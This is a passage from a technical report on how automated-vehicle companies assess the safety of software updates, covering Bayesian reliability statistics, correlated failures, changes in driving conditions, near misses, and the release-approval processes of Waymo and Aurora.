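| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per 100 km, controller and monitor together | 17 | 20 |

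The last controller would have crashed 26% less often without the monitor, yet the complete car crashed 18% more often. The controller had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to prevent crashes, so a larger share of the remaining dangerous situations were ones that the monitor couldn't handle either.

A company that tested the parts separately would have missed this. It might have measured the share of crashes the monitor prevented with the second controller and assumed it would stay the same. Averaged over all traffic levels, that assumption predicts about 11 crashes per 100 km for the car with the last controller, but the actual figure was 17.

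The experiment does not show how often such reversals happen in real vehicles. The simulated car was extremely unsafe, and the researchers compared only five stages of training. The set-up also unrealistically favoured the monitor, which could not cause accidents. On a real road, a false alarm can make a car brake hard and be hit from behind. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the problem can occur, and conclude that a safety argument may not simply assume that it won't.

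That matters for both of the beliefs used to apply the old record to the new release. The standard example of unconditional improvement is a new monitor on an unchanged controller. Most updates to automated vehicles instead retrain the controller and keep the existing monitor, so the new vehicle may fail where the old one did not. The monitor was also the best available source of prior confidence in the vehicle as a whole. If its effectiveness depends on the controller, each retraining puts that confidence in doubt too. Terrosi and colleagues want companies to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, which they admit is far more work than testing them separately.

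### Failures that the company says it has fixed

Companies often update software because it failed in the field. After correcting the fault, the company would like to remove the failure from the record. It may even think it is being strict if it also discards the evidence of failure-free operation and restarts the test.

Littlewood and Wright argued against this in 1997, as Salako and Muhammad report in their 2025 paper. They recommended keeping both the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assuming that the fix has made no difference to reliability. Salako and Muhammad compare how many demands are needed, under two priors, to reach a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. One prior spreads belief evenly over all failure probabilities. The other keeps only a rough outline of that belief and assumes the worst about the rest.

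| Failures so far | Total demands, even prior | Total demands, conservative prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

Suppose the software fails on demand 3,000 and the company fixes it. With the even prior, a fresh start would require 4,602 more failure-free demands. Littlewood and Wright's rule requires 6,229 more. Their rule is stricter here no matter when the first failure occurs, because even a failure on the last demand of the original test would leave 4,627 to go.

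Under the conservative prior, continuing the count after a failure can require fewer further demands than starting again. If the failure comes on demand 30,000, a fresh start requires 46,861 more demands, but continuing requires only 22,320. Continuing is stricter only if the failure comes within roughly the first 5,500 demands. A cautious company would do both calculations and run the longer test.

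The rule is also weak when a product has a long service record. Suppose a product has handled 100,000 demands and failed once. Both totals for one failure are far below 100,000, so under the rule the company could ship the fix without testing it at all. The rule guards against a fix that achieves nothing, but the company needs separate evidence that the fix hasn't introduced a new fault.

Keeping fixed failures in the count also prevents misuse of the no-worse-than calculations, which apply only to failure-free records. If a company could delete each failure once it had issued a fix, every old release would have a failure-free record that the company could use as evidence for the next.

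## Why a clean operating record can mislead

The calculations so far assume that each demand was a separate trial, that future conditions will resemble past ones, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. A clean log cannot confirm these assumptions. A company can be wrong about them even if it logs the type of every failure and has good reasons to think its new release is an improvement.

### Demands that are not separate trials

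Suppose an automated truck misjudges distances on flooded roads. Floods are rare, but each one causes about 100 failures in a row, so over many years the truck fails on one demand in 1,000. Because these bursts start only about once in 100,000 demands, the truck has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 demands without a failure. If the failures were scattered at random, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000.

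Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe such systems with two numbers. One is the probability of failure per demand, $x$. The other, $\lambda$, is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of $n$ clean demands is then

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

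If $\lambda = x$, the demands are independent and this reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda$ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. The truck has $x = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.99$. After 10,000 clean demands, even an assessor who knew this $\lambda$ could conclude with 95% confidence only that the truck fails at most about 290 times per 10,000. The 3/n rule would give a bound of 3 per 10,000. The 10,000 clean demands provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones.

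At the extreme, when $\lambda = 1$, the system either passes every demand in the test or fails every one. Salako and Zhao point out that a system that misses a target of one failure in 10,000 demands can then have up to a 99.99% chance of a clean record, however long the test lasts.

Clustering can occur when difficult conditions persist, as in a flood, or when a first failure corrupts the software's memory and causes more failures. It can also occur when the test happens to contain only easy demands or uses a faulty detector that misses every failure.

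#### When more clean operation lowers confidence

An assessor rarely knows $\lambda$, but may suspect that demands are not independent. The assessor described earlier was 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and needed 1,730 clean demands to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. That assessor might also think there is a 5% chance that outcomes cluster.

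A sceptic can again imagine 1,000 systems, of which 800 are good and fail once in 10,000 demands, and 200 are bad and fail just over once in 1,000. But this time 50 of the bad ones are all-or-nothing systems, and nearly all of those 50 pass a test of any length.

| Clean demands | Confidence if demands are independent | Confidence with a 5% suspicion of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
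| 1,730 | 95% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 91% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

With the suspicion, confidence peaks at about 91% and never reaches 95%. It then falls because even a good system will probably fail at least once in 50,000 demands. After that many demands, only about five of the 800 good systems would still have a clean record, along with almost all of the 50 all-or-nothing systems.

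Salako and Zhao prove that this eventual decline happens however small the suspicion is. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) identifies an exception for software that might have no faults. A perfect system can produce a clean record of any length, so a longer record never counts against it. If an assessor is 70% confident that the software is perfect and has the same 5% suspicion, their confidence rises towards 93% and stays there. A simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor might qualify, but Salako and Zhao do not expect driving software that relies on machine learning to be free of faults.

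A few failures can also help build confidence. A system that has both failed and succeeded is not one that always fails or always succeeds, so a long clean run after an early failure can eventually bring confidence close to 100%. Each failure is still evidence against the car's safety, and Salako and Zhao find that it greatly increases the driving needed, especially if failures come one after another. If the suspicion that failures cluster is at least as strong as the initial confidence in the car, a few isolated failures leave the guaranteed confidence at zero permanently.

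These are worst cases, and assuming independence sometimes does little harm. Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall in a model that separates false alarms from misses. The results with and without the assumption stayed close for longest when the assessor began very confident in both the system and independence.

Salako and Zhao's model cannot represent software updates, so it applies to one release at a time. A release that lasts six weeks may never reach the point at which confidence falls. It has a related problem, though, because three thousand cars can drive 12.6 million miles in that time and still meet only one season's weather, and a single storm can affect all of them on the same afternoon.

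A clean record has no failures to examine, so engineers can look for clustering in hard braking or driver interventions instead. If interventions occur on one demand in 1,000 overall, but on one in five demands that follow an intervention, the demands are not independent. The company can then count storms, days or routes instead of individual demands, and spread its testing over more of them. It should also repeat the calculation, allowing for some doubt that the demands are independent. If the result changes a lot, more miles of the same kind will not help. Salako and Zhao advise looking for other evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations, such as checks that the tests include hard cases and that the failure detector works.

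### A different mix of conditions

Imagine a fleet that has completed a million trips without a failure, 1% of them in heavy rain. The 3/n rule gives these upper bounds at 95% confidence:

| Trips | Number | Upper bound, failures per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| Without heavy rain | 990,000 | 3.03 |
| In heavy rain | 10,000 | 300 |

The overall bound is 3 in a million, but for rain alone it is only 3 in 10,000. Now suppose that heavy rain rises to 20% of trips. Weighting the separate bounds by the new mix gives

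$$0.8 \times 3.03 + 0.2 \times 300 \approx 62 \text{ failures per million trips}$$

This is about 20 times the old overall figure, although neither the software nor the record has changed. The cars may handle rain well, but 10,000 trips are too few to show it.

The sum is only an illustration, because adding two separate 95% bounds does not give a joint 95% bound. With the original 1% of rain, the same sum gives 6 per million, twice the bound from the full record. To get a joint bound, an assessor can find the worst pair of failure rates that would still have had a 5% chance of producing a million clean trips. With 20% rain, the worst case is that every failure happens in rain, and the joint bound is 60 per million.

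The mix of driving conditions can change when the fleet moves to a wetter city, but an update can change it too. If the old release declined trips in heavy rain and the new one accepts them, the cars will drive in heavy rain more often even if the climate stays the same.

If the company logs conditions, it can easily detect this problem by comparing each week's mix with the mix in the record its safety case relies on. To get back to a bound of 3 per million with 20% rain, it would need 200,000 clean trips in heavy rain, 20 times as many as it has.

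#### Popov's case for separate conditions

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects to any "black-box" method, his term for one that uses a single accident rate for all miles. He proposes estimating a separate rate for each operating condition, along with the share of driving in each. Both estimates are uncertain and change as data arrive.

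In his invented example, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident. His inputs give these expected values:

| Condition | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | After | Share of driving, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 10% | 23% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 10% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 30% | 18% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 10% | 12.5% |

The expected accident rate improves in every condition, but the overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles because the cars drove in the worst condition far more than expected. If the mix of conditions had been as expected, the overall rate would have fallen to 1.95. A black-box calculation shows only the improvement.

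Popov's method treats the 500 miles as a sample of future driving. That is reasonable for ordinary service, but if the company had sent its cars into the worst condition to test them, the method would predict too many accidents. The company would then have to estimate the future mix of conditions from other data, such as customers' trips.

Separate rates also let a company reuse evidence. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) suggests taking the accident rate in each condition from the whole fleet and the mix of conditions from each car's own trips. A company planning to enter a new city could combine the fleet's rates with the mix it expects there. This works only if each condition, such as heavy rain, is about as difficult in the new city as in the old one.

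Dividing an operating record by driving condition leaves a much smaller record for each condition. Popov assumes, for simplicity, that miles driven in one condition provide no evidence about the others. A company that divides its miles among hundreds of conditions will have almost no evidence about most of them.

#### The dispute over conservative Bayesian inference

In the same talk, Popov says that CBI, though meant to be conservative, can give slightly more optimistic results than his own method when there are no accidents. He also says that after even one or two accidents, it becomes so pessimistic that it is too "brittle" for practical use.

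His settings show how large the second effect can be. Before the 500 miles, the assessor is 82% confident that the cars have at most 3 accidents per 1,000 miles. If two accidents then happen, an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a similar starting belief lowers that confidence to about 75%, while the CBI formula lowers it to about 0.02%.

As in Zhao and colleagues' calculation for driverless cars, the cause is the very low accident rate that the assessor treats as the minimum possible, here one per 100,000 miles.

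In reply to the first complaint, Salako and Muhammad say that CBI guarantees the most conservative answer only for a given set of evidence and a given statistical model. Popov gave his own method the data for each condition but gave CBI only the totals. Salako and Muhammad argue that CBI's results would have been conservative by comparison if it had taken the conditions into account. The reply is correct, but it also means that a company applying CBI to its total mileage cannot rely on the guarantee if its mix of conditions varies.

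They do not directly answer the charge of brittleness, but their remedy for a collapse in confidence also helps here. The remedy is to find evidence for a higher minimum failure rate. In Popov's example, raising the minimum to one accident per 1,000 miles would leave the assessor 56% confident after the two accidents, instead of 0.02%. Popov's starting belief gives less than a 3% chance to rates below one accident per 1,000 miles, so much of CBI's pessimism comes from lacking information that the ordinary calculation had. Real assessors may not have that information either.

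### A condition with no record at all

Neither method can produce evidence about conditions that the product has never met. For example, the navigation unit of the European rocket Ariane 5 used software that had worked well in Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always fitted. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times faster, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. A backup unit running the same software had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The flight computer then treated an error message from the unit as flight data and steered accordingly.

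The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had kept it because it was part of software that worked. They had protected some conversions against numbers that were too large, but not this one, because the values on Ariane 4 were well within the limit.

More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because none of them could have produced the input that triggered it. Splitting the record by flight condition would have helped only by showing that it had no entries for a trajectory like Ariane 5's. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the inertial reference unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory and that nobody had tested the unit with it. When investigators ran the software with data from the flight, it failed in the same way.

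Manufacturers can apply the same check to a software update. They can store the range of every important input that the old component received in service and compare it with the range it will receive from the new release. For example, if an unchanged brake controller will receive harder braking commands than before, the manufacturer should test those commands before relying on the controller's record.

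### Failures that never reach the record

#### Drivers who rescue the software

Drivers who supervise the software can hide even a large difference in safety between two releases. Suppose one release makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and its drivers fail to correct 1% of them, while another makes 10 and its drivers fail to correct 10%. Both have one crash per million miles, although the second would be ten times safer without a driver. The difference in attention is plausible, since people who rarely have to intervene may watch the road less closely.

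If the crash rate stays steady while the number of interventions changes, that suggests drivers' interventions are masking a change in the software. But the number of interventions is a poor measure of safety. Developers sometimes plot it over time and extend the trend, which Zhao and colleagues consider unsuitable for safety claims. Nearly all the interventions in Waymo's 2019 data were harmless in simulation, so the total could halve even as dangerous ones became more common. The total can also fall because the company tells its drivers to be less cautious. Counterfactual simulation, which models what would have happened without each intervention, gives a better estimate of safety.

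#### Violations that hurt nobody

Suppose a driverless car fails to give way at one pedestrian crossing in 500, and that somebody is stepping out in one in 200 of those failures. After 10,000 crossings, the car will have broken the rule about 20 times, but there is still a 90% chance that it has not endangered anyone. If the company logs only collisions and emergency braking, the record will probably be clean.

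Incomplete logging weakens the 3/n rule in a simple way. If the log captures a fraction $d$ of failures, the upper bound after $n$ demands with no logged failure is

$$\frac{3}{nd}$$

If a log captures only one failure in ten, the company needs ten times as many demands to support the same claim as it would with a log that captures every failure. The company can estimate $d$, the fraction of failures captured, by mixing recordings of known violations into the material it checks and counting how many its reviewers or software find.

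Complaints about behaviour that never appears in the log are a sign that the log may be incomplete. The company can look for this behaviour by checking a random sample of uneventful trips. If reviewers who reliably spot violations watch 3,000 random crossings and find none, they can be 95% confident that the car breaks the rule in at most 1 in 1,000 crossings. Software that checks every trip against traffic rules covers far more driving, but it can miss the same things the car misses if it uses the same detector.

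#### Places the fleet avoids

A route planner may steer cars away from a confusing junction, an operator may suspend the service in a storm, and drivers may switch off automation before roadworks. These can all be sensible precautions, but they also remove the hardest demands from the record. Popov jokingly gives the extreme case of an artifact that no one uses, which would be "the most reliable and safest".

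The company can find these gaps by comparing the trips that customers requested with the trips that the cars completed, and by mapping where and when people switched the system off. It should either limit its safety claim to the conditions the cars drove in or gather evidence about the rest. The safety case should list the restrictions as assumptions. If an update lets the planner use the confusing junction, the old record provides no evidence of how safely the car will cross it, even if the driving software is otherwise the same.

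### When near misses predict crashes

Near misses predict crashes best when the two have the same cause and differ mainly by luck. A car that follows too closely has to brake hard whenever the vehicle in front slows suddenly, and sometimes it cannot stop in time. If it follows even more closely, both hard braking and rear-end collisions should increase.

Near misses are a poor guide to crashes that have a different cause. If the software does not detect a person lying in the road, the car does not brake, and a log of hard braking contains no warning before the impact. An update that made such missed detections more common could even reduce the number of hard stops.

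A mathematical model that Popov built with researchers at Intel shows why it can matter which events a company counts as near misses. The simulated car meets a road hazard, such as another vehicle's manoeuvre, roughly every 20 seconds. When accidents could happen only after the car overlooked a hazard or detected it late, the chance of an accident in about 9,000 hours of driving stayed below 4%. Varying how long the car overlooked a hazard, from about one to three seconds, made no visible difference. But when the car also mishandled one in a million of the hazards it detected correctly, the chance of an accident rose to about 80%. A company that counted only overlooked hazards would have missed the main danger in that car. Several of the model's accident probabilities are assumed, so the result does not show which kind of failure dominates on real roads.

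The definition of a near miss should therefore not depend on how the software reacted. Engineers can calculate how close the vehicles came to colliding from their recorded positions, ideally measured by a sensor or detector that the driving software does not use. They can then check, for each type of crash, whether earlier releases with more near misses also had more crashes.

A rise in near misses after an update is a good reason to investigate, although the cause may be harmless, such as more cautious braking. Before a company treats a drop in near misses as evidence of fewer crashes, it needs to show that the update has not changed how often a near miss turns into a crash.

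## Deciding whether and how widely to release

A company has to decide whether to put new software on the road when it has an imperfect record of old releases and no field record of the new one. The 2025 paper on release approval by Favarò and colleagues describes the review Waymo uses to decide. According to Waymo's public summary, *Safe to Deploy*, the company carries out this review for new areas, new vehicle platforms and "safety-relevant software updates". Waymo therefore has to classify an update as safety-relevant before the review begins, and a mistake in the impact analysis could mean that a dangerous update is never reviewed.

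### Waymo's twelve criteria

The criteria fall into three groups: dealing with known hazards, predicting how the car will drive, and handling the problems that remain.

| Purpose | Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| | Cybersecurity | How an attacker could get in, and what harm could follow |
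| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that have not |
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a benchmark driver |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected collision rates, compared with human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
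| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | Situations that could seriously injure someone, and how often engineers discover new ones |
| Remaining problems | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each reported bug |
| | Risk management | Gaps between how the car should behave and how it does |
| | Field safety | New sources of harm in the operating fleet |

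Field data matter most for four of these. For predicted collision risk, analysts estimate collisions per million miles at each severity level and compare the results with human rates. They combine real collisions, simulated collisions and near collisions from both testing and past operation. Reviewers then consider how certain they can be of the difference from human drivers, how the release compares with earlier ones, and how it behaves in particular types of interaction. The last check is needed because a lower overall rate can hide a new problem with, say, cyclists.

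To check that a release follows the rules of the road, engineers first translate traffic law into testable requirements. The release has to reach minimum scores in groups of test scenarios. For the behaviours Waymo considers most important, analysts also use road data or simulated deployments to predict a rate of violations per mile or successes per encounter, which they compare with a target. This can expose a car that often breaks a rule without hurting anyone.

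Risk management covers missing or incomplete requirements. Engineers rate each gap by the likelihood and severity of harm. If a risk is still above "very low" after they have reduced it, it becomes an escalated issue with a deadline. The criterion requires the company to review and approve every escalated issue and meet every deadline, but it apparently does not require all of them to be closed before release. A release could therefore go out with a known problem that managers have accepted for a limited time.

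The field safety criterion covers the team that watches the fleet and can suspend all or part of the service. Before a release, the team can only have findings about earlier software. A good result on this criterion therefore shows that Waymo is ready to notice problems, but it is only weak evidence of how many problems the new release has.

### What earlier releases contribute

Waymo's reviewers combine tests of the new release with road data from approved earlier configurations that "remain behaviorally relevant". Favarò and colleagues say that the balance between the two may depend on how much the system has changed, but they give no test for when an earlier release stops being relevant and no formula for weighting its data. Waymo's experts therefore use judgement where the no-worse-than model would require them to state a number.

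When analysts estimate collisions, they also look for regressions. They compare the new release's predicted performance with that of earlier releases and link the differences to specific engineering work. If the predicted collision rate falls and nobody can say which change caused it, the cause could be chance or a new version of the simulator.

Reviewers also receive what Waymo calls a hillclimbing report, which compares quick-to-measure indicators across releases to confirm that a change has improved performance as intended. The report informs the decision but is not one of the twelve criteria. It is probably better at confirming an intended improvement than at finding an unintended harm. For example, the invented shuttle's dangerous new detector would have looked like an improvement if the indicator had been its average miss rate.

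### Who recommends and who approves

Each criterion has an owner, a technical expert who recommends targets before the review and then writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff considers all the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and the release. In 2020, the board consisted of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. Separate reviews check whether the company can operate the service and respond to incidents.

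Certified safety experts who neither designed nor ran this approval process led the team that wrote the safety case. The criteria's owners check that the case describes their methods correctly, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

Waymo's safety case also has a different subject from the small safety case for the automated truck. Waymo argues that its approval process, if staff apply it consistently, will ensure that each release is free of unreasonable risk. An update makes the truck's camera tests out of date, but not necessarily Waymo's argument. Even if that argument is reasonable in general, the decision about one release can still be wrong. After a bad release gets through, the company has to fix the software and work out which claim about its approval process was false.

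### Unpublished targets and expert judgement

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, and Waymo has no formula for combining the criteria. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though the paper mentions that a single event has blocked a deployment. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2023 that missing a target would delay approval. The 2025 paper allows more discretion, since it says that one failing indicator seldom establishes an unreasonable risk.

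There is a good argument for using judgement here. Suppose vehicles running a new release should have fewer collisions but will get stranded more often near fast roads. To weigh the two in a formula, the company would need to know how many strandings are as bad as one collision, and Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single figure. A strict pass mark on every criterion could also block a release that removes a serious hazard but narrowly misses the target for strandings.

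Koopman and Widen also reject relying on a single figure for net risk, partly because a lower total can hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable people. However, they want vehicles to meet several criteria at the same time. Waymo's approach does not guarantee this if a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another.

The secrecy is harder to defend. Waymo's reason is that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but must first agree on what to measure. A company can still publish its own targets, with definitions, before anyone agrees on common ones. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each review, which makes it harder to lower them after seeing the results, but outsiders can't verify that it does so or judge how strict the targets were. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends that developers state their release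 criteria in advance and track the results. Anyone could then compare the target with the later crash record. The Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) starts from the same problem, that most people affected by these vehicles can't fully check the industry's claims.

Independent audits help somewhat. Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, and confirmed that the programme followed an industry best practice and the standard ISO 15026-2. The announcement includes no findings on whether the targets were strict enough or whether a particular release met them.

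### Aurora's closed safety case

Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, uses the safety case as a condition for launch. Its engineers start with a general framework and select the claims that apply. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving with an operator on board and almost 500 without one. A team collects evidence for each claim, and the company closes the claim once it considers the evidence sufficient. Under the policy in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), Aurora must close the whole case before driverless operation begins and keep it closed as it adds routes and software.

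Aurora can close its safety case even if the truck hasn't passed every test. If the truck fails to meet a requirement, Aurora identifies the risk, and its Safety Review Board of senior leaders can accept that risk instead of having it removed. The board bases its final decision on a "holistic assessment of safety", and Aurora also considers business and legal risks in the release process. So Aurora relies on judgement too, although its claims are more specific than Waymo's criteria.

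Aurora reported that 97% of its driverless safety case was closed at the end of October 2024, and promised investors that it would not launch driverless operations until the rest was closed. If every claim counted equally, about 15 of almost 500 were still open. Outsiders could use the percentage to follow the work, but not to judge how dangerous the open problems were. In *Guiding the Industry*, Aurora's chief safety officer, Beuse (2025), says the company launched in April 2025 and closed safety cases for several later releases.

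In 2026, the consultancy Edge Case reported on a three-month audit of Aurora's safety case. It examined the structure of the whole argument and chose a sample of claims to check against the evidence, which goes further than confirming that a company has suitable policies. However, Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says that its directors' links did not influence the report's content. Another limitation is that systematic methods for evaluating these safety cases are underdeveloped, according to *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026).

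The two companies' approaches could miss different problems after an update. At Aurora, a closed claim can become outdated if nobody realises that the update affects it. Waymo assesses the driving of each new release, so it might catch an effect that nobody traced, but only if its tests and criteria cover it. At both companies, senior leaders make the final decision. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) describes a similar board at a third developer, along with a way for employees to raise safety concerns anonymously.

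### Rollout as part of the decision

When Waymo's Safety Board approves a release, it also decides how widely to use it. It can:

- exclude difficult conditions, such as dense fog
- introduce the release gradually across the fleet and in each city
- cap the total number of miles
- divide those miles among cities according to how well the company understands each one.

A cap on mileage limits harm even if the company learns nothing from the first cars, because fewer miles mean fewer chances to crash. The first stage can also show that the release is worse than predicted, but often it won't.

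Suppose the company accepts one serious event per 10 million miles, but the new release is ten times worse and has one per million. If events are independent, the formula for failure-free demands gives the chance of completing a stage without one:

| Length of first stage | An acceptable release has no event | A release ten times worse has no event |
|---|---|---|
| 210,000 miles | 98% | 81% |
| 1 million miles | 90% | 37% |
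| 3 million miles | 74% | 5% |
| 10 million miles | 37% | under 0.01% |

With a stage of one million miles, the company would miss the problem more than a third of the time. Three million miles would nearly always reveal it, but an acceptable release would have a 26% chance of at least one event over that distance. If one release in ten is this bad and the others are acceptable, a release that has an event in its first million miles still has a 58% chance of being acceptable. The company should therefore investigate the cause of an event as well as count it.

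Even the shorter of these stages may be too long for a product that changes often. If 300 of the invented fleet's 3,000 cars ran a new release for a week, each driving 100 miles a day, they would cover only 210,000 miles, and the bad release would have an 81% chance of passing. A release would need to cause serious events at about 140 times the accepted rate to have a 95% chance of causing at least one that week. In a stage this short, the company has to rely mostly on more frequent signs of trouble, such as near misses and broken traffic rules.

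A longer stage can still prevent a lot of harm. If all 3,000 cars ran the bad release for six weeks, they would drive 12.6 million miles and have about 13 serious events. If the company instead began with a three-million-mile trial and withdrew the release at the first event, the average would fall to about 1.4 events, even if the company never withdrew a release that had passed the first stage.

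These figures assume that the first cars to get the update meet the same conditions as the rest of the fleet. If the update handles heavy rain badly and the company tries it in a dry city, it could pass that stage no matter how many miles the cars drive. Gradual rollout also has a drawback when the update fixes a fault, because the cars still waiting for it keep the fault. This applies to hazards like the one Waymo introduced around school buses in 2025.

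### Confidence bootstrapping

A small chance that a new design is very unsafe can account for most of the risk in its first use. Strigini (2025) illustrates this with imaginary airliners. Suppose 90% of newly certified models have at most one accident per 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one per 100 flights. A passenger who doesn't know which kind a new model is faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the unsafe models. With the same numbers, 500 flights without an accident would cut the risk on the next flight to about seven in a million, because few of the unsafe models would have gone that long without one.

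Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this idea into a method for deciding how fast to expand a fleet. In their method, confidence bootstrapping, a little confidence justifies a little operation, and if that goes well, it justifies more. They start from Strigini's question of whether a system will get through its next stretch of operation without an accident. The confidence horizon is the longest stretch for which confidence that there will be no accident meets the required level.

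Suppose that, of 1,000 systems, 920 will never cause an accident and 80 are flawed. As in other conservative Bayesian calculations, a sceptic chooses the most damaging failure rate for the flawed ones. This rate is low enough for 56 of them to complete the first period safely, but high enough that only about nine of those 56 also complete a further period five times as long. So 976 systems have a clean record after the first period, and about 929 of them (95%) stay clean through the second.

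An assessor who starts with 92% confidence that a system is free of dangerous faults can thus extend a clean record fivefold. Less prior confidence supports a shorter extension:

| Future operation, as a multiple of the clean record | Prior confidence needed to be 95% sure of no accident |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |

Suppose the company runs its new release on 300 cars for the first week. With 92% prior confidence and no accidents, it can justify 1,500 car-weeks of further operation. The full fleet of 3,000 would use that up in half a week, so the company might put the release on 1,500 cars for the second week. If that week is also accident-free, the company has 1,800 car-weeks without an accident and can justify another 9,000, enough for the whole fleet to run for three weeks. It would repeat the calculation before those weeks ran out.

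Fleet growth can sharply shorten the horizon in calendar time. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles operate safely for two years, which would justify another ten years with the same five. If a factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon is about 15 months.

#### What the calculation assumes

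The company needs its prior confidence before the first car drives. In the first week there is no driving record to use, so the guaranteed chance of avoiding an accident is only 92%. The evidence for that figure has to come from engineering and testing.

The company must also have that prior confidence that the release has no dangerous faults, or is so safe that accidents are negligible over the period. Confidence that it meets the accepted rate of one serious event per 10 million miles would not be enough. If the company used all 3,000 cars from the third week, the release would drive about 9.7 million miles in six weeks, and a release that just met the accepted rate would have a 62% chance of at least one serious event. For the method to work here, the company would need to be 92% confident that the rate is closer to one event per billion miles, which would reduce that chance to about 1%.

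The model also requires demands to be independent and future conditions to match past ones. A single accident reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in early operation, when an accident would be a strong warning, but not for a large fleet, which will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe. They think the method suits vehicles that do fixed tasks in places such as mines, and cars in early deployment on public roads.

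For updates, the main obstacle is that the software must stay the same. Bishop and colleagues say that a company could keep counting the old release's operation if it convincingly showed that the change had not reduced safety, but they left the combined calculation to future work. Salako and Muhammad report that later research has combined operation before a change with prior confidence that the software is free of faults, which helps when data from after the change are scarce. Without such an argument, the company must return to a small first stage after every update.

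### Positive trust balance

Confidence bootstrapping starts with a number for prior confidence. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose a way to decide on release without one. The problem they start from is circular, because only large-scale operation can show that a driverless car is safe enough, but the company can't justify large-scale operation without that evidence.

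Under one proposal, a company could release a car with less certainty about its safety than traditional safety engineering requires, in return for stricter monitoring afterwards. The expected level of safety must already be acceptable, but the uncertainty around it may be larger than usual. To qualify, the company has to do as much testing and simulation as practicable, follow rigorous engineering standards, use safety performance indicators to find and correct problems in service, and maintain an open safety culture.

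Testing leaves uncertainty because events that are rare individually can be common collectively. Koopman and Wagner imagine a company with 100 million miles of recorded driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, there are 50 kinds of hazardous event, each happening on average once per 100 million miles. On average, about 18 kinds will be missing from the recordings. Together, these will occur about once every 5.5 million miles, so a large fleet will soon meet events that its developers never saw.

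Koopman and Wagner want companies to learn from problems before they cause crashes. They oppose waiting for several deaths to establish a trend, and they reject the argument that initial standards can be low because later updates will fix the bugs. Their approach allows small pilot deployments, but before starting one, the company must expect it to be safe enough.

Koopman and Wagner assume that near misses are much more common than accidents and share causes with them, and that the company will act on what it finds. They do not say how much uncertainty is too much, so two companies could follow the approach and reach different decisions about the same release. Other road users bear the risk while the company learns. Koopman later listed the risk that testing imposes on vulnerable people among the ethical concerns about driverless cars, and pointed out that no rule required independent technical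 oversight of safety.

Frequent updates make it harder to rely on feedback from service. Koopman and Wagner rely on it partly because repeating a full road-testing campaign before every update would probably be unaffordable. But when a release lasts only six weeks, much of the feedback may arrive after that release has been replaced. The company can update less often, or show which parts of the feedback still apply to the next release.

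## What regulators require when an approved product changes

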